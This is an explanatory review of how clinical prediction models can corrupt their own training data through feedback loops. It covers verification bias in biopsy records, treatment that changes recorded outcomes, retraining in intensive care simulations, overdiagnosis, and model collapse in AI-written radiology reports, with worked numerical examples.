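A developer may retrain a model at a few hospitals and then offer it to many. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study how well a model trained on a sample performs in a wider population when both may react to it. In the worst case, these reactions make the predictions come true in the sample but fail in the population. Pathologists at a pilot hospital might accept nearly every flag, making the retrained model look accurate, while those elsewhere distrust it and overrule even correct flags. The mathematical guarantee has to cover this extreme case, but it is not a forecast.

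The guarantee weakens as more of the sample responds to the predictions. Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with records of 60,147 German job seekers. For 1,816 of them, or 3%, at least one recorded feature changed within 14 days. With 95% probability, the model's error in the population would exceed its training error by at most 0.3, on a scale where a fifty-fifty guess scores 0.69. The 3% accounted for 0.29 of that margin. The calculation is only an illustration, because applying the guarantee properly would require records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable.

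A hospital would need to count the diagnoses that pathologists changed because of the model. Pathologists could enter one diagnosis before seeing the model's output and another afterwards. If 120 of 1,000 diagnoses changed, Rodemann and colleagues' formula would put the share changed in the wider population below 13.7% with 95% confidence. This bound holds only if the 1,000 cases represent the wider population, which cases from one enthusiastic hospital probably wouldn't.

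Rodemann and colleagues also find that the original model has a tighter guarantee than any retrained version. They recommend keeping the original model and using the later data to estimate how strongly people respond. But a tighter guarantee doesn't ensure better performance, and the original model may go out of date.

### Testing with random predictions

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a direct test for outcome performativity. Researchers assign positive and negative predictions at random and compare the outcomes. Random assignment is necessary because the cases a real model flags differ from those it doesn't, so their outcomes would differ even if nobody saw the flags.

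If p₁ and p₀ are the shares of positive outcomes after positive and negative predictions, the estimated number of cases needed in each group is:

N = 3.84 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

Suppose pathologists diagnose melanoma in 20% of lesions with a random flag and 15% without one. The formula gives 444 lesions per group. If the rates are 16% and 15%, it gives about 10,000. With these sample sizes, the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance, so the test would miss it about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly twice as many lesions.

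Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on datasets with simulated effects they had added, and on logs from an online fashion store that had placed items on its pages at random. Placement affected men's clicks but not women's. The effect on men's clicks was so small that the test detected it only about half the time with samples of 100,000. Gower-Winter and Krempl know of no dataset made explicitly for studying outcome performativity.

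Random melanoma flags would be hard to justify in patient care, but researchers could show them to pathologists re-reading stored slides. Any difference in diagnoses between flagged and unflagged slides would reflect the flag's influence, since the lesions could not change. But the pathologists might soon stop trusting flags that were right only by chance, so the test could understate the influence of an accurate model.

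A deeper problem in live care is that the test assumes recorded outcomes are reliable, so it couldn't distinguish a change in the patient from a change in the label. It also compares only overall rates, so it could miss flags that raise the melanoma rate for some lesions and lower it equally for others.

### How well the assumptions fit clinical models

Strong convexity excludes many of the models used to read slides and scans. Logistic regression with a standard penalty satisfies it, but a neural network's loss generally has many low points, and retraining on nearly identical data may end at a different one. Rodemann and colleagues call the condition "arguably restrictive". They cite a 2023 paper by Mofakhami and colleagues that drops it but makes stronger assumptions about how the data shift. Those assumptions may be harder to check in a clinic, because a developer chooses the loss but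 doesn't control how clinicians respond.

Hardt's main results avoid the difficulty by following a model's predictions instead of its parameters. But they assume that each retraining finds the best possible prediction for every case, as though data were unlimited. Perdomo and colleagues give a guarantee for limited data, but the number of cases it requires grows exponentially with the number of measurements per case. That number is already impractical for the 47 features in the intensive care simulations, let alone for the pixels of a scanned slide. Retraining may still settle when these conditions fail, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

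Researchers have seldom estimated the sensitivity ε for a clinical model. In the mammography experiment, radiologists appear to have copied the AI in 37% to 60% of cases. If w had similar values in routine care and the clinicians' own threshold stayed fixed, retraining would settle, but the developer's adjustment would end up 1.6 to 2.5 times its intended size. These figures are rough because the experiment used only one set of simulated suggestions. Estimating ε would require comparable clinicians to read the same cases with at least two models, because ε describes how records change when the model changes.

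## When AI decides who is tested and treated

In the retraining examples so far, every lesion had a label. In practice, a mole gets a pathology diagnosis only if someone biopsies it, and treatment can change the outcomes that hospitals later record. Most of the evidence for both effects comes from proofs and simulations, many of them about loans or hospital deaths rather than diagnoses.

### Cancers nobody biopsied

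Suppose a screening model examines 1,000 skin lesions and flags 200, and dermatologists biopsy only those. Assume for now that a biopsy always gives the right answer.

| | Cancer | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and biopsied | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Not flagged, no biopsy | 20 | 780 | 800 |

The model finds 80 of the 100 cancers, so its true sensitivity is 80%. But the hospital knows of only those 80, so the model's recorded sensitivity is 100%. This distortion, called verification bias, arises when a test's result determines who gets the reference standard.

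A developer training the next model must decide how to handle the 800 lesions that have no biopsy. Leaving them out gives the old model a false-positive rate of 100%, because it flagged all 120 benign lesions that remain. Labelling them benign gives a rate of 13.0%, close to the true 13.3%, but puts 20 cancers into the training set as benign lesions. The Kentucky researchers took the second approach in their test set by counting rejected reports as non-reportable.

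The damage depends on what the 20 cancers look like. If they are scattered at random among the 800 lesions, only 2.5% of those lesions are cancers, and even a model trained on perfect labels might reasonably clear them. But suppose 50 of the 800 are pink lesions without dark pigment, and 15 of these are cancers. With correct labels, the next model would learn that 30% of pink lesions are cancers, not far below the 40% among the lesions that the old model flagged. In the archive, however, all 50 are labelled benign, so the next model will probably clear pink lesions too, and every further round will add more of them to the archive as benign.

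A biopsy can correct a false alarm, but a missed lesion gets no biopsy, so its negative label is never corrected. The archive therefore loses positive labels, and the next model may flag fewer lesions. Copied false positives have the opposite effect, because they lower the threshold for flagging a lesion. A model that influences both which lesions are biopsied and how the biopsies are read pushes the labels in both directions.

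Misses can also accumulate. Suppose each new model learns only from the previous round's labels and finds 80% of the kinds of cancer those labels contain. True sensitivity would fall from 80% to 64% and then 51%, while recorded sensitivity would stay at 100%. Dermatologists would slow this decline if they also biopsied lesions they found suspicious but the model did not flag. Some labels would also be corrected when a missed cancer grew and the patient returned, though that might take years.

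Verification bias may have affected a 2022 study of a real alert system on home breathing machines for sleep apnoea. Patients whose machine raised an alert had a clinical review, an electrocardiogram, a blood test and a heart ultrasound. For the other patients, researchers only searched existing medical records. *Cheyne–Stokes respiration detected via CPAP devices as a digital biomarker* reviews whether these machines can reveal heart disease, and warns that the higher rate of heart problems in the study's alert group may partly reflect the more thorough search. If so, a model trained on those results would overestimate how well the alert predicts heart disease.

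### When the easy cases disappear

Selection can also make a model appear less accurate than it is. In the simulated deployment on Stanford records, only the hard-to-predict blood tests remained, and the model's measured AUC was up to 20% below its true value. A hospital that relied on this measurement might switch off a model that was working as intended.

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* also tested both kinds of selection on artificial data, with a model whose true sensitivity was 75%. Measured sensitivity was 63% when hard cases were more likely to have labels and 85% when easy cases were.

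The paper's remedy is to withhold a small share of alerts at random. For those patients, doctors order tests as usual, and the results enter the record. If the software withholds 5% of alerts, each of these results counts 20 times in the calculation to represent the tests that doctors skipped. In the simulations, the weighted AUC matched the true AUC. Because the software withholds alerts at random, nobody has to guess why doctors follow some alerts and ignore others.

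Random blood testing means a few unnecessary needle sticks. For moles, the hospital would have to biopsy a random 5% of the unflagged lesions, or 40 of the 800. On average, these would include one cancer. Each sampled lesion represents 20, so that cancer would be counted as 20, which gives the right total. But more than a third of the time, a sample of 40 would contain no cancer, and the hospital would conclude that its model missed nothing. A reliable estimate would require several times as many biopsies, nearly all of them on harmless lesions.

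### How far retraining can go wrong

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies the convergence theorem when labels exist only for the cases a model selects. It proves that retraining just once on those cases can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows.

The proof needs only two kinds of case, which can stand for two kinds of patient. Everyone in this artificial population is ill. One patient in ten has a visible sign of the disease (x = 1), and the other nine don't (x = −1). The model has one adjustable number, θ, which can lie anywhere from 0 to some maximum B. It gives each patient a score of θx and turns the score into a probability of illness:

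probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

The hospital tests everyone whose score is at least 0. If θ is above 0, those are exactly the patients with the sign.

When all patients have labels, the best value of θ is 0, which gives everyone a probability of 50%. Any higher value raises the probability for the one patient in ten who has the sign and lowers it for the other nine, who are also ill. When only tested patients have labels, everyone in the data has the sign, so raising θ always improves the fit and retraining moves it all the way to B.

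If B is 5, the retrained model gives patients with the sign a 99.3% probability of illness and those without it 0.7%. Its average error is 0.007 on tested patients but 4.5 on the whole population, compared with 0.69 for a fifty-fifty guess. A hospital that starts with θ at 0 tests everyone and keeps the right model, but one that starts even slightly above 0 loses that model at the first retraining and never gets it back.

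In this example, the model doesn't affect anyone's health or behaviour, so the failure comes entirely from missing labels. The loss also curves upward, as the theorem requires. Retraining can therefore settle on a stable model that is wrong about nine patients in ten. But the example is deliberately extreme, because the model can't classify everyone as ill and the tested group includes no healthy person. The proof rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show how far a melanoma model would drift.

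Valdrighi and colleagues propose to keep the untested cases in the training data and prepare for the worst about them. For each one, the developer sets a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the chance of a positive label, perhaps 10% and 30%. Training then uses a loss at least as high as the model would incur at the less favourable end of that range. Tested cases keep their ordinary loss. For a simple linear model, one such update stays close to the update that complete labels would have given:

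distance ≤ (R/γ) × average of (u − l), counting tested cases as zero

R is a limit on the size of the measurements, and γ is the strong convexity constant from the original theorem. If 80% of lesions have no biopsy and the range for each is 20 percentage points wide, the average width across all lesions is 0.16. Narrowing the ranges to 10 points would halve it. The method may not converge, but if retraining with complete labels would converge, repeated updates stay within a fixed distance of the model that retraining would reach.

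The ranges come from similar cases that have labels. Suppose 20% of biopsied lesions of one kind turn out to be cancer, and the developer knows that this chance changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of difference in appearance. An unbiopsied lesion that differs by 0.4 units must then have a 14% to 26% chance of being cancer. As successive models select different lesions for biopsy, more of the unbiopsied lesions closely resemble one with a label.

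The experiments concern lending, where a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 400 rounds of decisions with 100,000 applicants each, using real credit score data to set up the population. Approval also changed applicants' later scores. By the end, the ranges for rejected applicants averaged 16% to 24%, and the worst-case method had come closer than the other methods to the model trained with every label. Adding data from earlier rounds to ordinary retraining barely helped, because much the same people were missing from that data.

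The method's weak point is the figure of 15 percentage points per unit, because data on accepted applicants alone can't show how quickly the chance of repayment changes among rejected ones. The main experiments assumed that the bank knew the figure, and a supplementary one estimated it from a small number of applicants accepted at random. So a hospital would again need some random biopsies. It would also need a measure of how much two lesions differ, which is harder to define for photographs than for credit scores. Even then, the method would only keep a model from overestimating the chance that pink lesions are benign, and wouldn't find the cancers among them.

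### Treatment that changes the outcome

As in the palliative-care and readmission examples, a prediction can change even an objective label such as death, because doctors give or withhold treatment in response. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from intensive care, one where doctors give treatment and one where they withhold it.

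A model warns that a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors prevent it with fluids and hydrocortisone, so the correct warning looks like a false alarm.

In the second example, a hospital has a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body when the lungs fail, but offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a patient with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get the machine and dies. Other such patients also die without it, and a model retrained on their deaths predicts a 0% chance of survival. If the machine later improved enough to save these patients, the hospital wouldn't find out, because none of them would be on it.

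Preventing the outcomes a model predicts distorts monitoring even if nobody retrains the model. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* took a published model and simulated extra treatment for patients it flagged. The model's measured AUC fell as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although its ability to predict untreated outcomes had not changed.

Records from before machine learning have this problem too, because hospitals already used warning systems. Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *The early warning paradox*, used data from King's College Hospital in London to show that evaluations of a new model can give paradoxical results when researchers overlook existing warning systems. If an earlier system had prompted doctors to rescue the patients it flagged, a new model that flags the same patients would get no credit for recognising them.

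### Accurate models that harm patients

A high AUC after deployment can be the result of harm, though it is usually taken as a good sign. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and the hospital reserves treatment for patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the policy withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

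Suppose that when everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 of 100 with fast-growing ones survive six months. The model's AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, only patients with slow-growing tumours get radiotherapy. Of these, 60 still survive, but only 20 of the patients with fast-growing tumours do. The AUC rises to 0.71 because the 20 additional deaths widen the difference in survival between the groups. A model retrained on the new records would predict even lower survival for patients with fast-growing tumours.

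Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUC after deployment indicates harm:

| Patients treated under the model | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
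| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example is in the first row. The sepsis example resembles the last row, if doctors gave no early treatment before they had the model. In that case, treating high-risk patients brings their outcomes closer to everyone else's, so the AUC falls because the treatment works. A hospital that withdrew or retrained its model every time the AUC fell would do so here even though the model was helping patients.

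The table applies to a simplified hospital that divides patients into two groups, used to treat them all alike, and sees the same mix of patients as before. Real hospitals already treat some patients and not others, so they can't look up their own case in the table. The table still shows that a stable or rising AUC doesn't prove a model safe.

Good calibration is no better as a safeguard. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 30% risk of death, and the death rate among such patients is 30% both before and after doctors start using the model to choose treatments. The predictions were right both times, but any changes in treatment left the death rate the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

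### Simulated damage in intensive care

Vaid and colleagues measured how quickly prevention could spoil training data, using records from about 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They call it a label inversion when a model's influence changes a recorded outcome. In every scenario, they set the models' thresholds to catch 90% of events. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results from the journal version, as percentages of the original value:

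| Scenario | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A death-prediction model learns from patients whose care it influenced | Specificity falls by 9% to 39% after one retraining |
| A new model | Developers build a death-prediction model after a kidney-injury model has been in use | Specificity falls by 8% to 15% |
| Two models at once | Doctors use both models on the same patients | Each model lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

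The largest loss in the first row corresponds to the preprint's fall from 0.44 to 0.27, and deaths from neglect may explain part of it. In that simulation, 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, and 1% of the patients the model correctly cleared died from neglect. If one patient in ten would die without the model, then among 1,000 patients the model would give 90 correct warnings, which would prevent about 4 or 5 deaths. It would also correctly clear 396 survivors, about 4 of whom would then die from neglect. So prevented deaths and deaths from neglect would change similar numbers of labels.

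The neglected patients may do damage out of proportion to their number. A threshold set to catch 90% of 100 deaths can miss only 10. If 4 of the deaths are now patients who looked healthy, they take up 4 of those 10 misses, so the threshold has to fall to catch more of the others, and the model then flags many more survivors. Vaid and colleagues criticise earlier work on feedback loops for assuming unrealistic levels of neglect, but their own main result may depend on neglect more than one would expect from the 1%.

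In the second scenario, the use of an older model that predicts kidney injury damages a new model that predicts death. The new model's training data contained 1,074 deaths, and 404 of them followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When 5% of the older model's correct warnings prevented such a death, only 18 labels changed, yet specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58. When 50% of the correct warnings prevented one, 185 labels changed and specificity fell to 0.54. The AUC fell by only 0.03 at most. The new model tended to overestimate risk, whereas the retrained model in the first scenario underestimated it, so a developer couldn't correct both with the same adjustment. A developer who didn't know about the kidney model would also have no reason to look for the problem.

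In the third scenario, doctors act on one model's warning and the patient's condition changes, so the other model's prediction no longer fits the patient. This invalidated 118 of 23,053 kidney predictions when doctors acted on 10% of predictions, and 5,841 when they acted on 75%. The labels are still correct, but a hospital could easily mistake the resulting drop in accuracy for a reason to retrain.

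Vaid and colleagues tried two fixes for the first two scenarios. One removed the data of patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, and the other kept it but added a marker. Neither fully restored specificity after retraining. Models trained with the marker tended to rely on it too much and did worse on new patients. Both fixes require a record of which predictions doctors acted on. Without one, a hospital might have to discard the data of every patient the model had flagged, including most of the patients who died.

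Models that are never retrained can also perform worse than those that are. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested models on emergency patients from 2018 to 2023. A model that was never retrained had an average AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.893 for one retrained every six months. These were simulated deployments on past records, so the models could not have influenced who was admitted, and the study measured the benefit of retraining on labels that were independent of the model.

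### Estimates from a working hospital

In October 2020, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto began using CHARTwatch, a model that warns of deterioration in patients on the medical wards. Before deciding whether to retrain the model, researchers at the hospital tried to measure how much its warnings had changed the labels. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, a poster by Colacci, Adam and colleagues, presents the results. Two members of the team also worked on the 2020 feedback-loop simulation.

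Researchers followed 100 consecutive alerts, surveyed clinicians about each one as it happened, and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Agreement was associated with further action, such as ordering tests or starting treatment. An alert that a clinician expected or rejected is less likely to have changed the patient's care, and so less likely to have changed the label.

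The researchers then simulated retraining with alerts that prevented the bad outcome 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The 10% setting came closest to what they had observed. For CHARTwatch, each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up. If each retraining lowered the AUC by 1.5%, five would lower it by about 7%.

This is much less than the 9.5% that Vaid and colleagues' model lost after one retraining, even though they assumed only 5% of warnings prevented a death. The two studies used different patients, outcomes and retraining schemes, and the deaths from neglect may explain some of the gap. The Toronto estimate deserves more weight for a hospital like St. Michael's because it draws on observations of real alerts. But 100 alerts is a small sample, nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without an alert, and the retraining was simulated.

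Before retraining, Colacci and colleagues also tried removing every patient who had an alert but no bad outcome, since the alert might have prevented one. They conclude that this may reduce the contamination. However, it also removes correct labels. Suppose 40 of 100 patients with alerts would have deteriorated without treatment, and treatment saves 4 of them. The records then contain 36 bad outcomes and 64 patients who stayed well, 60 of whom had false alarms. Removing all 64 eliminates the 4 misleading labels, but the next model then has no examples of the old model's false alarms to learn from.

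A comparison with patients who had no alerts can help estimate how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented, but it can't identify which patients would have had them. The main clinical evaluation of CHARTwatch used this design. It compared 13,649 general-medicine admissions from before and after the model's introduction with 8,470 admissions to other units that had no alerts, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*.

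### Why survival can't expose overdiagnosis

A recorded diagnosis may be wrong from the start, and treatment can destroy the evidence that would have revealed the mistake. Vaid and colleagues consider diagnostic models immune to label inversion because treatment can't change what a patient had when the doctor made the diagnosis. This is true of the disease, but it doesn't guarantee that the recorded diagnosis is correct.

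Overdiagnosis is the diagnosis of a disease that would never have harmed the patient. The mole in the story may be an example. A patient who stays well after surgery could have had either a melanoma or a harmless mole, so the good outcome can't refute the diagnosis of melanoma, even though it seems to confirm it.

A model that increases overdiagnosis can appear to improve survival. Suppose pathologists diagnose 100 melanomas a year, and 10 of those patients die of the disease within ten years, so ten-year survival is 90%. After they start using a model, they diagnose 150 a year, but the extra 50 are all harmless. The same 10 patients die, and survival rises to 93%. If the extra 50 had been dangerous melanomas that surgery cured, survival would also be 93%.

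Data from outside the archive would show the difference. If the extra diagnoses were dangerous melanomas, fewer people would later come to hospital with advanced disease, and melanoma deaths across the population would fall. If they were harmless, deaths would stay the same. But population figures take years to change, and other improvements in care also affect them. They also don't show which of the 50 labels are wrong, which a developer needs to know to correct a training set.

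In the example of the 1,000 lesions, every biopsy gave the right answer. Suppose instead that the same problem leads pathologists to call 20 of the 120 benign biopsied lesions melanoma. With the 80 real cancers found by biopsy, the archive then records 100 melanomas, which matches the true number. But 40 of its 1,000 labels are wrong, because 20 benign lesions are labeled melanoma and 20 melanomas that were never biopsied are labeled benign. Checking only the melanoma rate would not reveal these errors.

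Over the next few years, 15 of the 20 missed cancers might grow until the patients returned, and the hospital could correct those records. Nobody would correct the 20 false melanomas, because surgeons had removed them and the patients were well. The archive would then contain 115 melanoma labels, 20 of them false, and 5 real melanomas would still be unlabeled. A model trained on these labels would be more likely to overcall melanoma than to miss it. Finding out how many of the 20 had been harmless would require following similar lesions that were left untreated.

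## How far model collapse applies to diagnostic labels

In the archives described so far, the slides and measurements came from real patients, and models influenced only the labels, outcomes or choice of cases. Research on model collapse mostly concerns generative models, which produce text or images and can therefore generate all of a later model's training data. Warnings about medical AI often rely on this research, but its evidence consists of laboratory experiments and proofs about simple distributions, not observations from working hospitals.

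### How rare cases disappear

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes a process in which each generation of models pollutes the next one's training data. In early collapse, models lose information about rare cases. In late collapse, their output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

Sampling alone can make a rare diagnosis disappear. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 diagnoses, one of them a rare tumour. A model learns the proportions exactly and generates 1,000 new diagnoses at random, so each has a 0.1% chance of being the tumour. The chance that none is the tumour is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If none is, the next model has no example of the tumour, and no later model can bring it back. After five generations, the tumour would be gone from 73% of such archives.

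A more common tumour lasts longer in the archive. If the archive starts with 10 cases, the tumour has an even chance of having vanished after about 27 generations. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) similarly finds that the time before a model loses a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word originally occurred.

Measurements lose their spread in a similar way. Suppose a model fits a bell curve to n values and generates n new ones for its successor. On average, the standard estimate of the variance is only (n − 1)/n of the true value, because it measures spread around the sample's own mean. After five generations, 59% of the variance remains with 10 values per generation, compared with 99.5% with 1,000 values. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance eventually reaches zero even if the estimate corrects for this shortfall.

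Real models can collapse faster because they may be too simple for the data or learn it imperfectly. When *ForTIFAI* (2025) added noise to the estimates of a bell curve, the extreme values disappeared much sooner.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model on encyclopedia text. They trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

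### Replacing old data or adding to it

The proofs of collapse assume that each generation's data replace the previous generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding new data to the old, training successive language models on simple children's stories. Error on the original kind of story rose from one generation to the next when new data replaced the old, but stayed the same or fell when new data were added.

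Their mathematical version is closer to diagnosis, because the cases stay the same and only the labels change. In each round, the current model relabels the same T cases, with random noise of variance σ². A new linear model with d adjustable numbers then learns from the labels. The expected error of the nth model is:

with replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

with accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

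If each new batch of training data replaces the old data, the tenth model has 10 times the first model's error. If the batches accumulate instead, the tenth model has 1.55 times the first model's error, and no later model exceeds 1.64 times, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data.

This limit holds only if the noise averages out to zero. Suppose every batch after the first comes out 0.2 units lower than the current model's predictions. With accumulation, the total shift is 0.2 × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which is 0.39 after 10 batches, 0.84 after 100, and grows without limit. With replacement, the shifts would be 1.8 and 19.8. Keeping old labels therefore greatly slows a drift in one direction but can't stop it.

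In an experiment with generated faces, the error still rose slowly when models trained on accumulated data, and the faces lost minor details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone.

Researchers disagree partly over how to define collapse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) contrasts research that defines it as growing error with research that defines it as lost variety. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided when the error stays below a fixed limit. A model could meet that standard even if it no longer diagnosed a rare disease, because missing a disease that affects one patient in 10,000 hardly changes the average error.

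### Reports on real X-rays

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* reports the most direct medical experiments. In one of them, a model learned to write reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays from radiologists' reports. Each of its four successors started from the same base model and learned from real X-rays paired only with its predecessor's reports. Starting from the same base model each time rules out repeated training as the cause of any decline.

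| Measure | Trained on radiologists' reports | Fourth successor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports that were distinct | 96.2% | 0.9% |
| Different words used | 8,186 | 94 |
| Sensitivity for five critical findings | 80% | 8% |
| False reassurance | 13.3% | 40.3% |

False reassurance means that a report stated "no acute findings" when the X-ray showed a critical finding. Real images offered little protection because the model could learn what to look for only from the reports. Once nearly all the reports were the same, it could reproduce them without using the image.

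The software settings may have sped up the decline. The model generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable wording, instead of drawing words at random. The settings also strongly penalized repeated words. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, a penalty of the same size doubled the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

Text-only models also lost rare findings. After four rounds, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in a sample of radiology reports from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A larger, newer model trained on eye-clinic notes used 78.5% fewer terms for the subtypes of glaucoma. Its vocabulary more than tripled, but the added words were irrelevant, so a hospital that monitored vocabulary size would have seen an apparent improvement.

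Some of the paper's figures conflict. It reports both a 55% and a 70% fall in an overall safety score, but the score fell from 0.843 to 0.381, which is 55%. Detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) falls from 82% to 30% in one passage, while in another the share of images reported as showing it rises from 34.2% to 95.2%. The last model also classed 95.2% of images as normal, so it would have classed at least nine in ten images as normal while also reporting a pneumothorax in them. A text search that counted "no pneumothorax" as a finding could produce this pattern, but the paper doesn't explain it. The figures for false reassurance are consistent throughout, so they are safer to rely on than those for individual diseases.

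In a separate experiment, two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries until each was fit for use. The summaries were for 25 patients and came from four generations of a model. The physicians did not know which generation had produced which summary.

| Generation | Trained on | Text rewritten | AI text kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real summaries | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| 2 | Generation 1's summaries | 65.4% | 47.7% |
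| 3 and 4 | The previous generation's summaries | 87.6% on average | Below 22% |

The paper concludes that the documents become "clinically useless after just two generations", but the editing data support a weaker claim. Physicians kept nearly half of the model's text after it had been through one round of training on AI text, and roughly a fifth after two rounds. Using drafts that need that much editing after two rounds may well take more time than it saves. But the summaries were poor from the start, since physicians had to rewrite more than half the text from the model trained on real ones.

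### Mixing in real reports

The same paper tested three remedies on GPT-2, starting with 5,000 radiology reports. The table gives the results for the fourth successor. The first model's perplexity, about 5.4, follows from the paper's other figures.

| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports | Different words used |
|---|---|---|
| AI reports only | 211.5 | 62 |
| AI reports only, growing to 25,000 | 346.6 | 84 |
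| 25% real | 8.19 | 43 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.09 | 93 |
| 50% real | 6.81 | – |
| 75% real | 6.21 | – |

The paper suggests that 50% to 75% real data may be necessary. However, the first 25% brought almost all of the improvement in perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts what radiologists write. The model with 25% real data still used an even smaller vocabulary in its own reports than the model with none.

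Filtering kept the AI reports that most resembled real ones and favoured the most unusual real reports. This more than doubled the vocabulary but hardly changed perplexity. In a parallel experiment with generated X-rays, a filtered mix with 25% real images was nearly as effective as an unfiltered mix with 50%.

Adding more AI reports made the perplexity worse, but the score of 211.5 had a spread of ±209, so the difference may not be reliable. The result doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who also found that errors grow when larger data sets contain only synthetic data. None of the medical experiments tested accumulation, in which the original reports stay in the training set and each later batch is added to them.

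### What carries over to diagnosis

In *Clinical Model Autophagy*, Shih (2026) applies model collapse to medical records. Shih describes collapse as inevitable when generative models train on synthetic data, and warns that AI would gradually turn records of complex diseases into benign averages. Shih acknowledges that nobody has yet observed this at scale in clinics. Collapse is inevitable when models learn only from their predecessors' output, but diagnostic archives seldom consist entirely of such output.

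Diagnostic labeling differs from model collapse experiments in three ways. The slides and scans still come from patients, so unusual lesions keep appearing in the data even if their labels are wrong. Clinicians can reject a model's diagnosis, whereas nobody corrected the X-ray reports between model generations. Developers also usually keep at least some older labels. These differences make complete collapse unlikely, but they don't prevent the loss of rare categories or recorded uncertainty.

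A diagnostic model can erase a rare category from the training labels faster than random sampling would. Suppose 1,000 lesions look alike to the model, and 30 of them are a rare type of melanoma. A model that always gives the most probable answer labels all 1,000 as the common type. If clinicians accept every answer, the rare type disappears from the new labels in one round.

If clinicians correct half of these mistakes, each new batch contains 15 cases of the rare type. That is too few, but the number doesn't fall further as long as the clinicians keep their skill. The older labels would also still include the original 30. The more likely result is a model trained on too few rare cases, as may already happen in automated registry coding.

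Training labels can stop reflecting doubt about a diagnosis even when no category disappears. Suppose pathologists working alone label 60 of 100 similar lesions "nevus" and 40 "melanoma". The mix of labels shows that the diagnosis is doubtful, and a model trained on them would give the next such lesion a 40% probability of melanoma. If the software displays only the likelier diagnosis and pathologists accept it, they will label the next 100 such lesions "nevus". A model trained on both batches would put the probability of melanoma at 20%, and one trained only on the second would put it close to zero.

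The text experiments produced an extreme form of this false certainty. After four rounds of training on AI reports alone, GPT-2's perplexity was 1.08 on its own reports, close to the minimum of 1, but 211.5 on radiologists' reports. A hospital that checked the model only on recent AI-written records would have found it nearly perfect.

### Taori and Hashimoto's calibration condition

*Data Feedback Loops*, by Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto, is a better guide to diagnostic labels than most collapse research because it studies a setting where the inputs are real, the old data are kept, and people supply some of the new labels. If each round adds m human labels and n model labels, the paper's upper limit on bias is δ(m + n)/m. This limit depends on consistent calibration.

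The condition concerns one chosen statistic, such as the share of lesions labelled melanoma. A training method meets it if, on average, the share in the model's labels is within δ of the share in its training labels. This must hold however people might have labelled those inputs. In the example of the 100 doubtful lesions, 40% of the training labels are melanoma and none of the model's labels are, so δ is at least 0.4.

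A model that called a random 40% of these lesions melanoma would meet the condition almost perfectly. But it would match the pathologists' labels only 52% of the time, compared with 60% for a model that always answered "nevus". No hospital would choose diagnoses at random, either. Showing and storing the 40% probability would preserve the uncertainty without making the diagnosis random.

Two image experiments show how much the first model's calibration matters. In one, half the pictures were of dogs, and the first model labeled close to half as dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share it labeled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Its accuracy improved during those rounds because it had more data.

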